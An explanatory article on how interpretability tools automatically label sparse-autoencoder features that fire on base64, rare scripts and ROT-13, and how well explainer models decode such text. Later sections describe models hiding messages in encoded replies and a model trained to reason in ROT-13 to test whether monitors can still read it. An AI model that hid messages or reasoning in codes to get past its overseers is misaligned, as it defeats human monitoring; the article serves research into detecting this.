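# Automatic labels for neural-network features that fire on encoded or rare-language text

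## How sparse-autoencoder features are labelled automatically

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, split a language model's internal activity into many thousands of components called features. In automatic labelling, a second language model writes a short description of each feature, such as "month names", which becomes its label. Nobody can inspect all the features by hand, so a researcher who wants the ones for medical advice or profanity depends on the labels to find them.

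To label a feature, the second model reads passages on which the feature was active. This works reasonably well when the passages are in ordinary English. But some features are active on text that a reader must first decode, such as base64 (a scheme for writing computer data as letters and digits). Others are active on languages and scripts that the second model reads badly, or on strings that take specialist knowledge to interpret, such as DNA sequences. Labels for these features may be wrong, too general or missing, in which case researchers can't tell from the labels what the model under study has learned about the text.

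### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network, every token has an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, each the output of one neuron. Interpreting the model one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suggest the cause is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works because only a few of the concepts are present at any one time.

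A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to undo the mixing. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. In the version of Bricken and colleagues it has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

Here **x** is the activation vector of one token. The matrix *W*ₑ holds learned weights, with one row for each feature, so multiplying by it produces one number per feature. The vectors **b**ₑ and **b**_d are learned offsets. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, which leaves most entries of **f** at exactly zero. Each feature is a direction in the space of activation vectors, stored as a column of *W*_d, and the matching entry of **f** gives its strength on this token. The decoder multiplies each direction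 by its strength and adds them up to produce **x̂**, which should be close to **x**.

Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over billions of activation vectors:

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up all the feature strengths, which pushes the network to use few features at a time, and the number λ sets how much this matters relative to accuracy. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used the same matrix for both halves, and newer designs replace the ReLU or the penalty. All these versions take in and output vectors, and their training uses no words, so a finished feature has an index number and a direction but no name.

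A sparse autoencoder's feature dictionary is the full set of features it has learned. If superposition is the right account, the dictionary must have more features than the layer has neurons, and in practice it has far more. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and the larger dictionaries continued to yield new, rarer features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical size as 16,384 to 262,144 features. Smaller dictionaries can also include features for uncommon text. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens of Bricken and colleagues' model, yet a dictionary of 4,096 features included one that was active mostly on Arabic script, which accounted for 81% of its active tokens.

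### From a text corpus to a label

Kim and colleagues report that studies that check features by hand typically cover about a hundred. Automatic labelling predates the use of sparse autoencoders on language models at this scale. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe single neurons of the older GPT-2 and then grade its own descriptions. OpenAI, their employer, released the results for all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. A little over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more.

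Features turned out to be easier to describe than neurons, and in July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published open-source software that labels them automatically. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full procedure behind that software, which is now a library called Delphi. Other groups change the numerical settings but mostly keep the order of the steps.

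The first step is to run a large body of text through the model and record which features are active on which tokens. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, mostly web text, in stretches of 256. The software then picks activating examples for each feature, meaning short passages on which it was active. Paulo and colleagues took 40 passages of 32 tokens each, but some features had fewer. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% were never active on the 10 million tokens. Labelling projects commonly set a minimum number of examples. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, dropped features with fewer than 20.

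The choice of passages affects the label a good deal. For one feature, the passages with the strongest activations produced a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths produced a broader label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broad label correctly predicted the feature's behaviour on 93% of test passages, compared with 74% for the narrow one, although both fairly described the passages used to produce them. A wider sample does not always help. For a food feature, the strongest examples produced a clear label, while the mixed sample produced a vague one about prepositions and articles that did hardly better than chance.

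Next the software has to turn tokens back into readable text. This is easy in English, but in many other scripts a single character can take up several tokens, because the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) falls back on the bytes a computer uses to store the character. For example, Bricken and colleagues report that the Arabic letter ث becomes two tokens, one per byte, and that their Arabic feature was typically active only on the last token of such a character. Software that prints only the active token therefore has just one of the letter's two bytes to print.

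The readable passages go to the explainer, the language model that writes the label. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. The software puts double angle brackets around the active tokens and lists their strengths below the passage. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) prints examples for a feature that responds to dates. The strongest, at 22.78, begins "As of January 1, more than one of every 100 adults"; another, at 20.76, contains "Updated March 19, 2003"; a third, at 15.03, mentions a general's retirement on 1 January 2007. A person could easily name the pattern after reading a few dozen of these. The explainer also identified it, describing the feature as active on parts of date expressions, in particular the day of the month.

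The prompt of Paulo and colleagues requests a short description of what the examples have in common. One line of it matters for difficult text: "If the examples are uninformative, you don't need to mention them." An explainer that can make sense of thirty passages and not of the other ten is therefore free to describe the thirty, and the label will carry no trace of the rest. (This is an inference from the wording of the prompt, not a measured effect.)

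Explainers also differ in what else they receive. One current prompt on Neuronpedia, an online directory of features, supplies 24 tokens of text around the point of strongest activation, plus the ten next tokens that the feature makes most likely. Small changes to the prompt can determine whether the explainer finds the pattern. In one Neuronpedia example, a feature is active just before the number 8. Given an older prompt that concentrated on the active token, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the feature "citation numbers". A newer prompt that lists the tokens after the active one produced the label "say 8".

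### Scoring the label

The explainer always produces a label, so researchers test whether the label is accurate. They give it to a scorer, a language model that has to predict from the label where the feature is active. A good label covers the text where the feature is active and excludes the text where it is inactive. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it also covers passages where the feature is inactive, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "stop" after "won't".

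Bills and colleagues used simulation scoring. The scorer receives the label and a passage divided into tokens, and predicts a strength for every token. With the label "month names" and a passage about a retirement on 1 January 2007, it should predict a high strength for "January" and nearly zero for every other token. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths and the real ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Scores are often modest. The first five features in one dictionary of Cunningham and colleagues scored between −0.11 and 0.57, with the lowest going to the label "actions performed by a subject or object". The method also takes a lot of computation because the scorer has to deal with every token separately. Paulo and colleagues report that testing a label on 100 passages takes about 105,000 input tokens with the less computationally demanding form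 of simulation, compared with 17,000 to 20,000 for the two methods they prefer.

Detection and fuzzing are two methods for scoring a label. In detection, the scorer receives the label and five whole, unmarked passages at a time, and answers 1 or 0 for whether the feature is active anywhere in each passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are bracketed, and the scorer judges whether the brackets are in the right place for the label. In EleutherAI's first version, some passages had brackets around the active tokens and others had them around randomly chosen inactive ones. For a label about months, the scorer should accept brackets around "January" and reject them around "retirement". In both methods the score is the share of correct answers, so chance level is 0.5 when half of the right answers are yes. In one comparison by Paulo and colleagues, the median label scored 0.74 on detection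 and 0.76 on fuzzing, while labels assigned at random scored 0.51 on each.

The same label can score well on fuzzing and poorly on detection. One label, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a scorer given "is" in brackets can confirm that it is such a verb. It scored 0.43 on detection, because linking verbs occur in almost any English passage and the label doesn't specify which ones count. Human ratings give the scores some support. When people rated how well 81 labels fitted their passages, the rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

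Most inactive test passages are random text, which makes the test fairly easy. Some researchers therefore add hard negatives, which are inactive passages that resemble the active ones. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects up to 50 passages on which that feature is inactive but another with a similar direction is active. In that study, a Qwen model and a Mistral model each write labels and test the other's. Both models still have to read the passages. In all of these tests, the label is the only information the scorer gets about the feature.

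### The published label, and where hard text gets in the way

Neuronpedia hosts many of the labels, and its search covers 50 million features and similar objects. Visitors can search for features by the meaning of their labels or enter a text to see which features are active on it. Each feature has a page with its label, the examples that activate it most strongly, and its activation density, which is the share of tokens on which it is active. The page also lists the feature's logit weights, which indicate which next tokens the feature makes more or less likely. These weights are calculated by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation vector into predictions, so they do not depend on any example text.

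Automatic labelling works well for feature 6446 in a 16,384-feature dictionary for Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia shows labels from three explainers, and they agree: "specific months mentioned in text", "Months of the year" and "month names". The feature's density is 0.093%, or roughly 4,400 tokens if that figure refers to the 4.7 million tokens of sample text behind the page. The logit weights, which the sample passages could not influence, also support the labels. The tokens that the feature makes more likely include "ruary" (as in "February"), "Fool" (as in "April Fool") and "eighteenth".

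According to Neuronpedia, one explainer labelled another month feature, from GPT-2, "months of the year, especially focusing on December", while another labelled it just "December". Only more text, such as a few dozen passages about March, could settle which is right. Some labels seem to have been published without anyone checking them. On Neuronpedia's list of recent additions, the label for one Gemma 3 27B feature is several pages of the explainer's working notes, which break off in the middle of a thought.

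A third month feature, from an earlier layer of Gemma 2 2B, shows the problem of other languages. Its only label is "month names and their abbreviations", but the tokens it promotes most, as listed by Neuronpedia, include the endings of month names in Greek (μβρίου), Finnish (kuuta) and Bulgarian (ември). This list is based on logit weights, which concern what the model is likely to produce next, so it does not prove that the feature is active on Greek or Finnish dates. It is a good reason to check, but someone who read only the label would not know to.

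Text that is hard to read can break the labelling process at five points:

1. The corpus may contain too little text in the relevant language or encoding, so that the software finds no examples and the feature stays without a label.
2. The software may display the text illegibly, with characters in fragments, so that the explainer has less to go on than the original model had.
3. The explainer may receive the text intact and be unable to decode it, in which case it can only describe what the text looks like or pick up on the few readable words nearby.
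4. The scorer may be unable to decode the text either, and then a correct label can fail the test while a vague one passes.
5. The label may be right for the examples that the explainer read and silent about other languages in which the feature is also active.

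## The base64 feature that fires on encoded ASCII text

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that a very small language model had a feature for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Base64 can also encode images and cryptographic keys, and an encoded picture looks much like an encoded sentence. The researchers saw that the feature was active on some base64 strings and not on others, but they didn't know why until one of them recognised a fragment and decoded the rest.

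This feature matters for automatic labelling because the researchers described how they identified it, so readers can work out what an automatic explainer would have to know and do to reach the same label. Nobody has shown that an explainer got this feature wrong.

### One base64 feature becomes three

Bricken and colleagues decomposed this model's 512-neuron layer into dictionaries of different sizes. The model was a transformer, the standard design for language models, but it had only one layer. It learned from 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. They name each feature after its model, dictionary and number. For model A, dictionary A/0 has 512 features, A/1 has 4,096 and A/2 has 16,384, so A/1/1544 is feature 1544 in the 4,096-feature dictionary.

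A/0 has a single base64 feature, A/0/45, which seems to be active on every token of a base64 string. It also makes fragments such as "Qg" and "zA" more likely to come next. The feature is active on those fragments too, so it helps the model continue a base64 string.

Three features in A/1 fire on base64 strings. A/1/2357 (the "letters feature") fires mainly on letters, A/1/2364 (the "digits feature") fires mainly on digits, and A/1/1544 (the "text feature") fires on strings that encode ASCII text. ASCII is the standard that gives each English letter, digit and punctuation mark a number below 128. A/2 has many more base64 features.

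Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. As the dictionary grows, several narrower features replace one broad one. It happens with ordinary subjects too. A/0 has a feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose, which makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. A/2 has a version for machine-learning papers, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. They conjecture that the model has clusters of very similar features, and that a small dictionary has room for only one entry per cluster. Some features merge as others split, so the features don't form a simple tree.

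The three base64 features are a cluster of this kind. Their directions are close together because all three lead the model to predict more base64. Their encoder weights are further apart because these weights determine which of the three is active.

Splitting makes labelling harder here. "Base64 strings" is a complete label for A/0/45, and an explainer could produce it just by recognising what base64 looks like. The same label would be true of all three base64 features in A/1 but too broad for each of them. An explainer that recognises base64 but can't decode it would probably do well on the small dictionary and give all three features in the larger one the same label.

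### Letters, digits and the tokenizer

The letters feature and the digits feature differ because the tokenizer joins two adjacent digits into one token. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, it would split a string as [Bq][89][mp], never as [Bq][8][9][mp]. A single-digit token therefore indicates that the next character is not a digit.

This is true even if the string is completely random. Digits are 10 of the 64 characters in base64, so a model that can rule them out after a single digit makes better predictions. The two features' logit weights match this account. Both favour largely the same base64 fragments, but the digits feature gives much lower weights to digits. One of the paper's authors, who posts online as thebasepoint (2023), said there were exactly ten exceptions.

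A reader could label the digits feature "single digits in base64 strings" from the active tokens alone, because they are visibly digits. It is harder to find out why the feature exists, because that depends on how the tokenizer split the text, and an explainer that reads the passage as continuous characters can't see the splits directly.

Bricken and colleagues studied the letters feature most closely. They wrote a formula to rate how likely a string is to be random base64. It gives each of the 64 characters a probability of 1/64 and any other character almost none, then compares the result with ordinary text. The feature's strength had a correlation of only 0.38 with this rating. They attributed the low correlation mostly to the formula being too broad, since it also gives high ratings to hexadecimal strings (numbers written with the digits 0–9 and the letters A–F), for which the dictionary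 has another feature. The formula also treats all base64 as random characters, so it could not have distinguished strings that encode text.

A second model, trained from a different random starting point, had a close match for the letters feature in its dictionary, with a correlation of 0.85, so the feature is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The closest single neuron in the original model had a correlation of only 0.18 and also responded to code, HTML and parts of web addresses. The paper gives no comparable figures for the text feature.

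### How the researchers identified the text feature

According to thebasepoint, the text feature at first seemed to be active "kind of randomly on some strings and not others". Then Brian Chen, a co-author, noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAg", the base64 encoding of three spaces. In the paper, the clue is the longer token "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces.

The decoding is simple enough to do by hand. Base64 gives each of its characters a value from 0 to 63: A to Z are 0 to 25, a to z are 26 to 51, the digits are 52 to 61, and + and / are 62 and 63. Each value takes six binary digits, or bits. A computer stores data in bytes of eight bits, so four base64 characters (24 bits) hold exactly three bytes. For "ICAg" the steps are:

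1. The values of I, C, A and g are 8, 2, 0 and 32.
2. In six-bit form these are 001000, 000010, 000000 and 100000.
3. Joined together and divided into groups of eight, the same bits are 00100000, 00100000 and 00100000.
4. Each of these bytes is the number 32, which is the ASCII code for a space.

Computer code often has long runs of spaces that indent its lines. Any run of five or more spaces contains three that fill a complete group, so its encoded form always includes "ICAg". Someone who has looked at a lot of encoded source code may have seen this string hundreds of times and would find it a good clue, but to anyone else it looks no different from "Qg" or "zA".

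Chen then ran every example that activated the feature through a base64 decoder. According to thebasepoint, all of them decoded cleanly into plain text, usually snippets of code. In the paper, Bricken and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim that the strongest examples for the text feature contained stretches that decode as ASCII, while none of the strongest examples for the letters or digits features did.

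They say "stretches" because decoding works only from the right starting point. The characters come in groups of four, and an excerpt from the middle of a long string can begin anywhere within a group. Starting one character late shifts all the bits by six places and produces different bytes. The string "ICAgICAg" shows how much this matters:

| Characters skipped | Four characters decoded | Resulting bytes | Meaning in ASCII |
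|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ICAg | 32, 32, 32 | three spaces |
| 1 | CAgI | 8, 8, 8 | three backspace codes |
| 2 | AgIC | 2, 2, 2 | three control codes |
| 3 | gICA | 128, 128, 128 | none (outside ASCII) |

Decoding gives text from only one starting position in four, so Bricken and colleagues tried different substrings of each example and kept the one that decoded to the most printable ASCII characters. This rule is sensible, but it selects for the result they hoped to find, so it matters how often it would succeed by chance.

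### How often random strings decode to text

A byte has 256 possible values, and 95 of them are printable ASCII characters, from the space to the tilde. If a string encodes random bytes, the chances that three bytes in a row, or nine in a row, are all printable are:

$$\left(\frac{95}{256}\right)^3 \approx 0.051 \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{95}{256}\right)^9 \approx 0.00013$$

A group of four random base64 characters decodes to printable characters about 5% of the time. Three groups in a row do so about once in 7,500 tries. One of thebasepoint's examples of everyday base64, the video identifier "dQw4w9WgXcQ", decodes as expected for a random string. Its first four characters decode to the letter u, a form-feed code and the digit 8, and the next four decode to three bytes outside ASCII.

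Those odds are for one fixed place in the text, and searching for the best substring raises them. The feature displays in the paper show nine tokens at a time. Many base64 tokens are two characters long, so an excerpt might have about 20 characters. A group of four can start at any of 17 places in it. Each group has a 5.1% chance of decoding to three printable characters, so a random excerpt contains 0.87 such groups on average, and finding one is no evidence of encoded text. Nine printable characters take 12 base64 characters, which can start at only nine places. Searching all nine makes a chance match up to nine times more likely, but the probability is still at most 0.12%.

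How convincing the decoding is therefore depends on the length of the decoded stretches, and the rule sets no minimum. Two other facts make luck unlikely. Printable characters drawn at random look like "q]7 Zr", whereas the reported decodings are recognisable code. The letters and digits features also serve as a control, because a search that could find text in anything would have found it in their examples too.

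This calculation assumes that base64 without text in it encodes random bytes, which is only roughly true. Many binary files contain some text, such as names and headings, so a fair number of base64 strings encode a mix of text and other data. Bricken and colleagues don't report how the text feature behaves on those strings. They also don't report how strongly its activation correlates with the share of a string that decodes to text, though they could have tested this much as they tested the letters feature. The evidence for the text feature is good, but it consists of examples and a comparison, with no measured error rate.

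The label also describes where the feature is active, but not how the model recognises such strings. A one-layer model may not decode them. Encoded text uses a narrower range of characters than random base64. If the first byte of a group is printable, the first character of the group must be in I–Z or a–f, which leaves 24 of the 64 characters. The second character has only 24 possibilities too. The tokenizer also has a single token for "ICAgICAg", and tokenizers of this kind create long tokens for strings that are frequent in their training text. A model could learn from these patterns to group strings of encoded text together, much as a person might recognise written Finnish without understanding it.

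### What an automatic explainer would have needed

Bricken and colleagues also labelled the features of A/1 automatically, using Anthropic's model Claude 2 to write the explanations and score them. Anthropic put automatic scores in its online feature browser. But the paper, the thread by thebasepoint, and Bricken's Harvard thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), which retells the case, give neither a label nor a score for the text feature. So there is no basis for citing the feature as a known labelling error, and Claude 2 may have described it correctly.

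For each feature, Claude 2 normally received 49 passages: ten with the strongest activations, 24 with weaker activations, ten in which the strongest tokens appeared in other contexts, and five chosen at random. It also saw the tokens that the feature made most and least likely. Its instructions were to answer succinctly, without specific examples of tokens.

For the text feature, the list of likely next tokens would have been of little help. Fragments such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp" suggest base64 but don't show what it encodes. Even the format is harder to identify from such a list than a script would be, because a token like "fr" could be base64 or an ordinary abbreviation for French, while an Arabic letter can only belong to Arabic script. To learn more, the explainer had to decode the passages. If these were nine tokens long, like those in the displays, each held about five groups of four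 characters, with no sign of where a group began. Whether a language model can decode such passages unaided depends heavily on the model.

If Claude 2 had labeled the feature "base64-encoded strings", the label would have been true of every passage on which the feature was active. The scoring test used 60 passages. Ten were random and would rarely have contained base64. Another 20 showed the feature's strongest tokens in other contexts, but these could have shown that the label was too broad only where the other context was also base64 and didn't encode text. The number of such passages is unknown, so it's unclear whether the test could have distinguished the vague label from the exact one.

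No published study seems to have directly scored automatic labels on encoded-text features. The individual labels that exist for such features tend to name the format. One feature on Neuronpedia is labeled "encoded data/keys", and its longer description mentions the encoded contents of PEM blocks, a common wrapper for cryptographic keys and certificates. That description may well be complete, since keys are not text and would not decode to anything readable.

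Another feature, from the middle of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, has two labels that seem unrelated. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled it "MI", while OpenAI's o4-mini described strings typical of base64, "especially repeated two-letter uppercase/number tokens". Neuronpedia shows no activating examples for this feature, so a reader can't check either label. But the labels may be compatible, because certificates and keys in their usual binary format typically begin with the bytes 48 and 130, which base64 encodes as "MI". If the feature responds to the start of an encoded certificate, Gemini described the characters and o4-mini described the encoding, but neither mentioned certificates. This is a guess from the two labels, and a reader would need to know how certificates begin to make it.

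### Does reading features require rare expertise?

In the 2024 podcast episode *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, host Dwarkesh Patel and Bricken talked about the base64 features while discussing whether interpretability would work on models more capable than people. Bricken called the features an "alien example" of what a model learns from predicting the internet. His team had not understood the feature for encoded ASCII text until a colleague "who clearly knows way too much about Base64" saw what the strings that activated it had in common.

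(Bricken also said that the digits feature predicts more digits. The paper reports the opposite, and so does his later thesis. The tokenizer explanation only makes sense if the paper is right.)

Patel concluded that features in a much more capable model might be impossible for any human to interpret, since even a one-layer model had a feature that took esoteric knowledge to understand. He gave the example of a model that submits a million lines of code for review, and asked who could then tell two obscure features apart.

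One of Bricken's answers was that researchers can use a coarser description and treat all the base64 features as one. The label stays true, but it no longer distinguishes encoded text from an encoded picture, which would matter a great deal to a researcher looking for messages that a model has hidden in encoded form. He also suggested watching for unfamiliar features that suddenly become active. Such a warning can be useful without a label, although somebody still has to find out what it means.

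Bricken also answered that explainers sometimes have more relevant knowledge than the people who check them. He recalled a feature that a human annotator had described as active on Latin words, which the model narrowed down to Latin words that define plants. This is a single anecdote, and the Latin wasn't encoded, so the model needed a wide vocabulary rather than the ability to decode. It does support his broader point that explanations are limited by the explainer's knowledge, which may grow as models improve. He also proposed that a model could edit a text repeatedly and predict each time whether the feature would be active. For the ASCII feature, it could encode an English sentence and a run of random bytes and compare the results. An explainer with access to a decoder would not have to decode the text itself, but it would still need to choose the right comparison.

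The paper's more practical reply to Patel is its recommendation to start with a small dictionary to see the broad categories of behaviour, and then use a larger one for the details. A/0/45 had already shown that the model had a category for base64. A researcher who then found an unexplained feature among the base64 features of A/1 had much less to work out, and a base64 decoder was an obvious thing to try. Chen got the idea from recognising "ICAg", and the rest took only standard software. In principle, someone who had never seen "ICAg" could have routinely run the same decoder on every base64 example.

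In the interview, Bricken described how this could work for a dangerous subject in a large model. A dictionary with a few thousand features might have one for biology but none for anthrax. Researchers could then search for finer features only in text that activates the biology feature, instead of training a million-feature dictionary on everything. The other guest, Sholto Douglas, then of Google, warned that researchers might miss a fine feature because it sat under an unexpected broad one, such as anthrax somewhere near coffee cans. Bricken said this would surprise him, because related features tend to have similar directions, but that his team had not yet studied the question as much as he wanted. Later that year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a full-sized commercial model, so the search problem is no longer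 limited to small experimental models.

Starting with broad features also depends on being able to interpret them. Base64 is a public standard that is easy to recognise and can be decoded with free tools. The same 4,096-feature dictionary also has a feature for DNA sequences, which no decoder can turn into English. If a model had learned a private code that nobody could identify, a smaller dictionary would give one unexplained feature instead of several.

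Labels are more commonly limited by how much attention each feature gets than by expertise. According to thebasepoint, "countless features" looked like faults in the method while the authors were writing the paper, but careful inspection showed that nearly all of them reflected something real about the model. The text feature was one they inspected carefully. One of the authors scored 162 features and neurons by hand for their formal ratings of interpretability, and A/1 alone has 4,096 features. In an automatic pipeline, an odd-looking feature usually gets one attempt at a label, from an explainer that can't get a colleague's help with "ICAg".

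## Decoding ability of labelling models, and ROT-13 reasoning read from activations

An explainer's ability to label features for encoded text depends partly on whether it can decode the text. Researchers have tested the decoding ability of several language models used as explainers. Models that wrote many of the existing labels did very badly, while newer small models did much better, at least when told to decode.

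### How well the models decode

In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) encrypted 262 short texts with nine ciphers and gave the resulting 2,358 problems to 18 language models. The texts imitate private records, such as a sentence with someone's date of birth and passport number. One of the ciphers is ROT-13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so "Peter was born" becomes "Crgre jnf obea". Each prompt showed three texts next to their encrypted versions, and the model had to work out the rule and decrypt a fourth. An answer counted only if every character was correct.

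| Model | ROT-13 (%) | Reversed text (%) | Average of nine ciphers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.2 | 63.9 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3 | 10.7 | 25.9 |
| o1 | 59.9 | 14.9 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38.2 | 25.2 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.9 | 29.4 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The two lowest-scoring models matter most for labelling. Llama 3.1 70B, which Paulo and colleagues used as their explainer, solved about three of the 262 ROT-13 problems. GPT-4o mini did little better. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) chose it as their explainer in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* to be consistent with the labels on Neuronpedia.

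These scores probably understate how well an explainer could label features, because a label doesn't require a perfect transcript. The texts average 134 characters, so a model that got each character right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a perfect transcript only about 26% of the time (0.99¹³⁴), although its output would still be easy to follow. Li and colleagues also found that models often replaced a word with a synonym, which fails the test but would hardly affect a label.

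The synonyms suggest that the models decoded part of a text and guessed the rest from context. To make guessing harder, the researchers added noise to 40 of the most predictable texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59.2% to 25.1%, and o1-mini's from 24.3% to 5.8%. An explainer that guesses like this could produce a fluent label for text it mostly failed to decode, and that mistake would be harder to spot than the label "random letters".

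The prompts also made the task easier than an explainer's, because they included solved pairs and activating examples don't. When the researchers also named the cipher, DeepSeek-R1 gained 31.8 percentage points and o1-mini 14.5, but Claude gained only 5.3, so much of the difficulty for those two reasoning models was in finding the rule.

Models from 2026 can decode plain base64 and hexadecimal, the simplest case, with few errors. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies messages hidden in ordinary-looking replies, and uses replies containing plain base64 or hexadecimal strings as a control. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 86 of 87 base64 messages, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered all 87. On hexadecimal they recovered 53, 55 and 55 of 56, respectively. All three are the smaller, cheaper kind of model that a project with millions of features might use.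 Scoring was more lenient than in CipherBank because it ignored everything except letters.

Very small explainers would still be a poor choice. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) tested 15 models with 1 to 33 billion parameters on compression codes, which take many steps of bookkeeping to undo. Every model with 3.8 billion parameters or fewer scored near zero. Models above 14 billion did much better on two of the codes, but no model could do Huffman encoding, which gives common symbols shorter codes.

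### Decoding without being asked

All of these tests made it clear that the model had to decode something, and Tailor and colleagues even specified which encoding to expect. An explainer's task is to describe what some passages have in common, and "base64 strings" is a true answer that takes no decoding. A model that could decode all 87 messages might still give only that label. To test this, researchers could give one explainer the same passages twice, once with the usual prompt and once with an added instruction to decode anything encoded, and compare the labels. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

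Malware analysis comes a little closer. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (Kim, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave models 634 malicious scripts and asked for the web addresses, domains, IP addresses and file paths in them. The task description covers hidden values, but the model has to work out which strings hide one. The leading models recovered up to 91.7% of the items that were visible in the script, but only 31–46% of those that required following the script's logic. Some of that gap comes from failing to notice a hidden value and some from failing to work it out, and the results don't give a separate rate for either. When recovery became difficult, the smaller models often returned the example addresses from the prompt, which looked like answers but had nothing to do with the script.

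Activating examples are also short and cut off at both ends. This is a serious problem for base64, because most excerpts begin partway through a group of four characters. The software may also insert brackets around the active tokens in the middle of the string, which the explainer has to ignore to decode it. Truncation does less harm to ROT-13, because each letter stands for one other letter wherever the cut falls, so "gre jnf ob" still gives "ter was bo". But a short excerpt of any kind has fewer neighbouring words to check a guess against.

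The difficulty of cut-off excerpts remains an inference from how the encodings work. CipherBank doesn't test it, because even its short texts were complete. Most models did better on those short texts, and o1 scored 47.6% on texts averaging 70 characters and 34.4% on texts averaging 182. However, exact matching favours short texts. A model with 99% accuracy per character would get every character right 49% of the time at 70 characters, but only 16% of the time at 182.

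### Explainers with access to code

Software can decode base64 and ROT-13 exactly, so an obvious remedy is to let the explainer run a decoder. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that labels features of Gemma 2 2B and can execute Python, which includes decoders for both. The agent's instructions describe Python mainly as a way to run its other tools, which load examples and generate, refine and rank hypotheses. *SAGE* (2025) is another agent framework for labelling features. No published result seems to show how much a decoder or translator improves such an agent's labels.

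The closest measurement comes from the malware tests. Kim and colleagues gave a small open-weight model exact string utilities and also trained it for the task, which together raised its precision (the share of reported items that were correct) from 31% to 48%. The utilities mostly helped with unencoded items and made the model less likely to invent answers, while the training improved recovery of items encoded in standard ways. So a small model with a decoder won't necessarily use it where it is needed. A labelling project could avoid this problem by running common decoders on every example beforehand and showing the explainer any readable output.

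### A model that reasons in ROT-13

All of these approaches start from the text. Researchers can also try to read the meaning from the activations of the model that processes the text, and this has worked in one experiment. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, asked whether researchers could still follow a model that reasoned in a code. People who monitor reasoning models rely on reading the intermediate steps that these models write before they answer.

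No open model they tried would reason legibly in ROT-13 on request, even for a question as simple as the capital of Hawaii, so they trained one. They started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and collected its responses to ordinary user prompts. They converted only the reasoning to ROT-13, left the final answers in English, and fine-tuned the model on 85,500 of these examples. The ROT-13 versions took up more tokens than the English, because tokenizers are built for normal spelling. (An explainer that sees a fixed number of tokens would therefore see fewer words of ROT-13.)

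The test had 50 questions with two hidden steps. For one, the model had to name the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, which meant identifying Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. In its encoded reasoning, it named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for small spelling errors.

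### Reading the words with the logit lens

Fang and Marks read the activations with the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. At its last layer, a language model multiplies the activation vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logit lens does the same thing early, using the activation vector **h** from a middle layer ℓ:

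$$\mathbf{p}_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector as the model would before its final step, *W*_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The token with the highest probability is roughly what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. A feature's logit weights are computed in much the same way, by multiplying *W*_U by the feature's direction instead of the whole activation vector.

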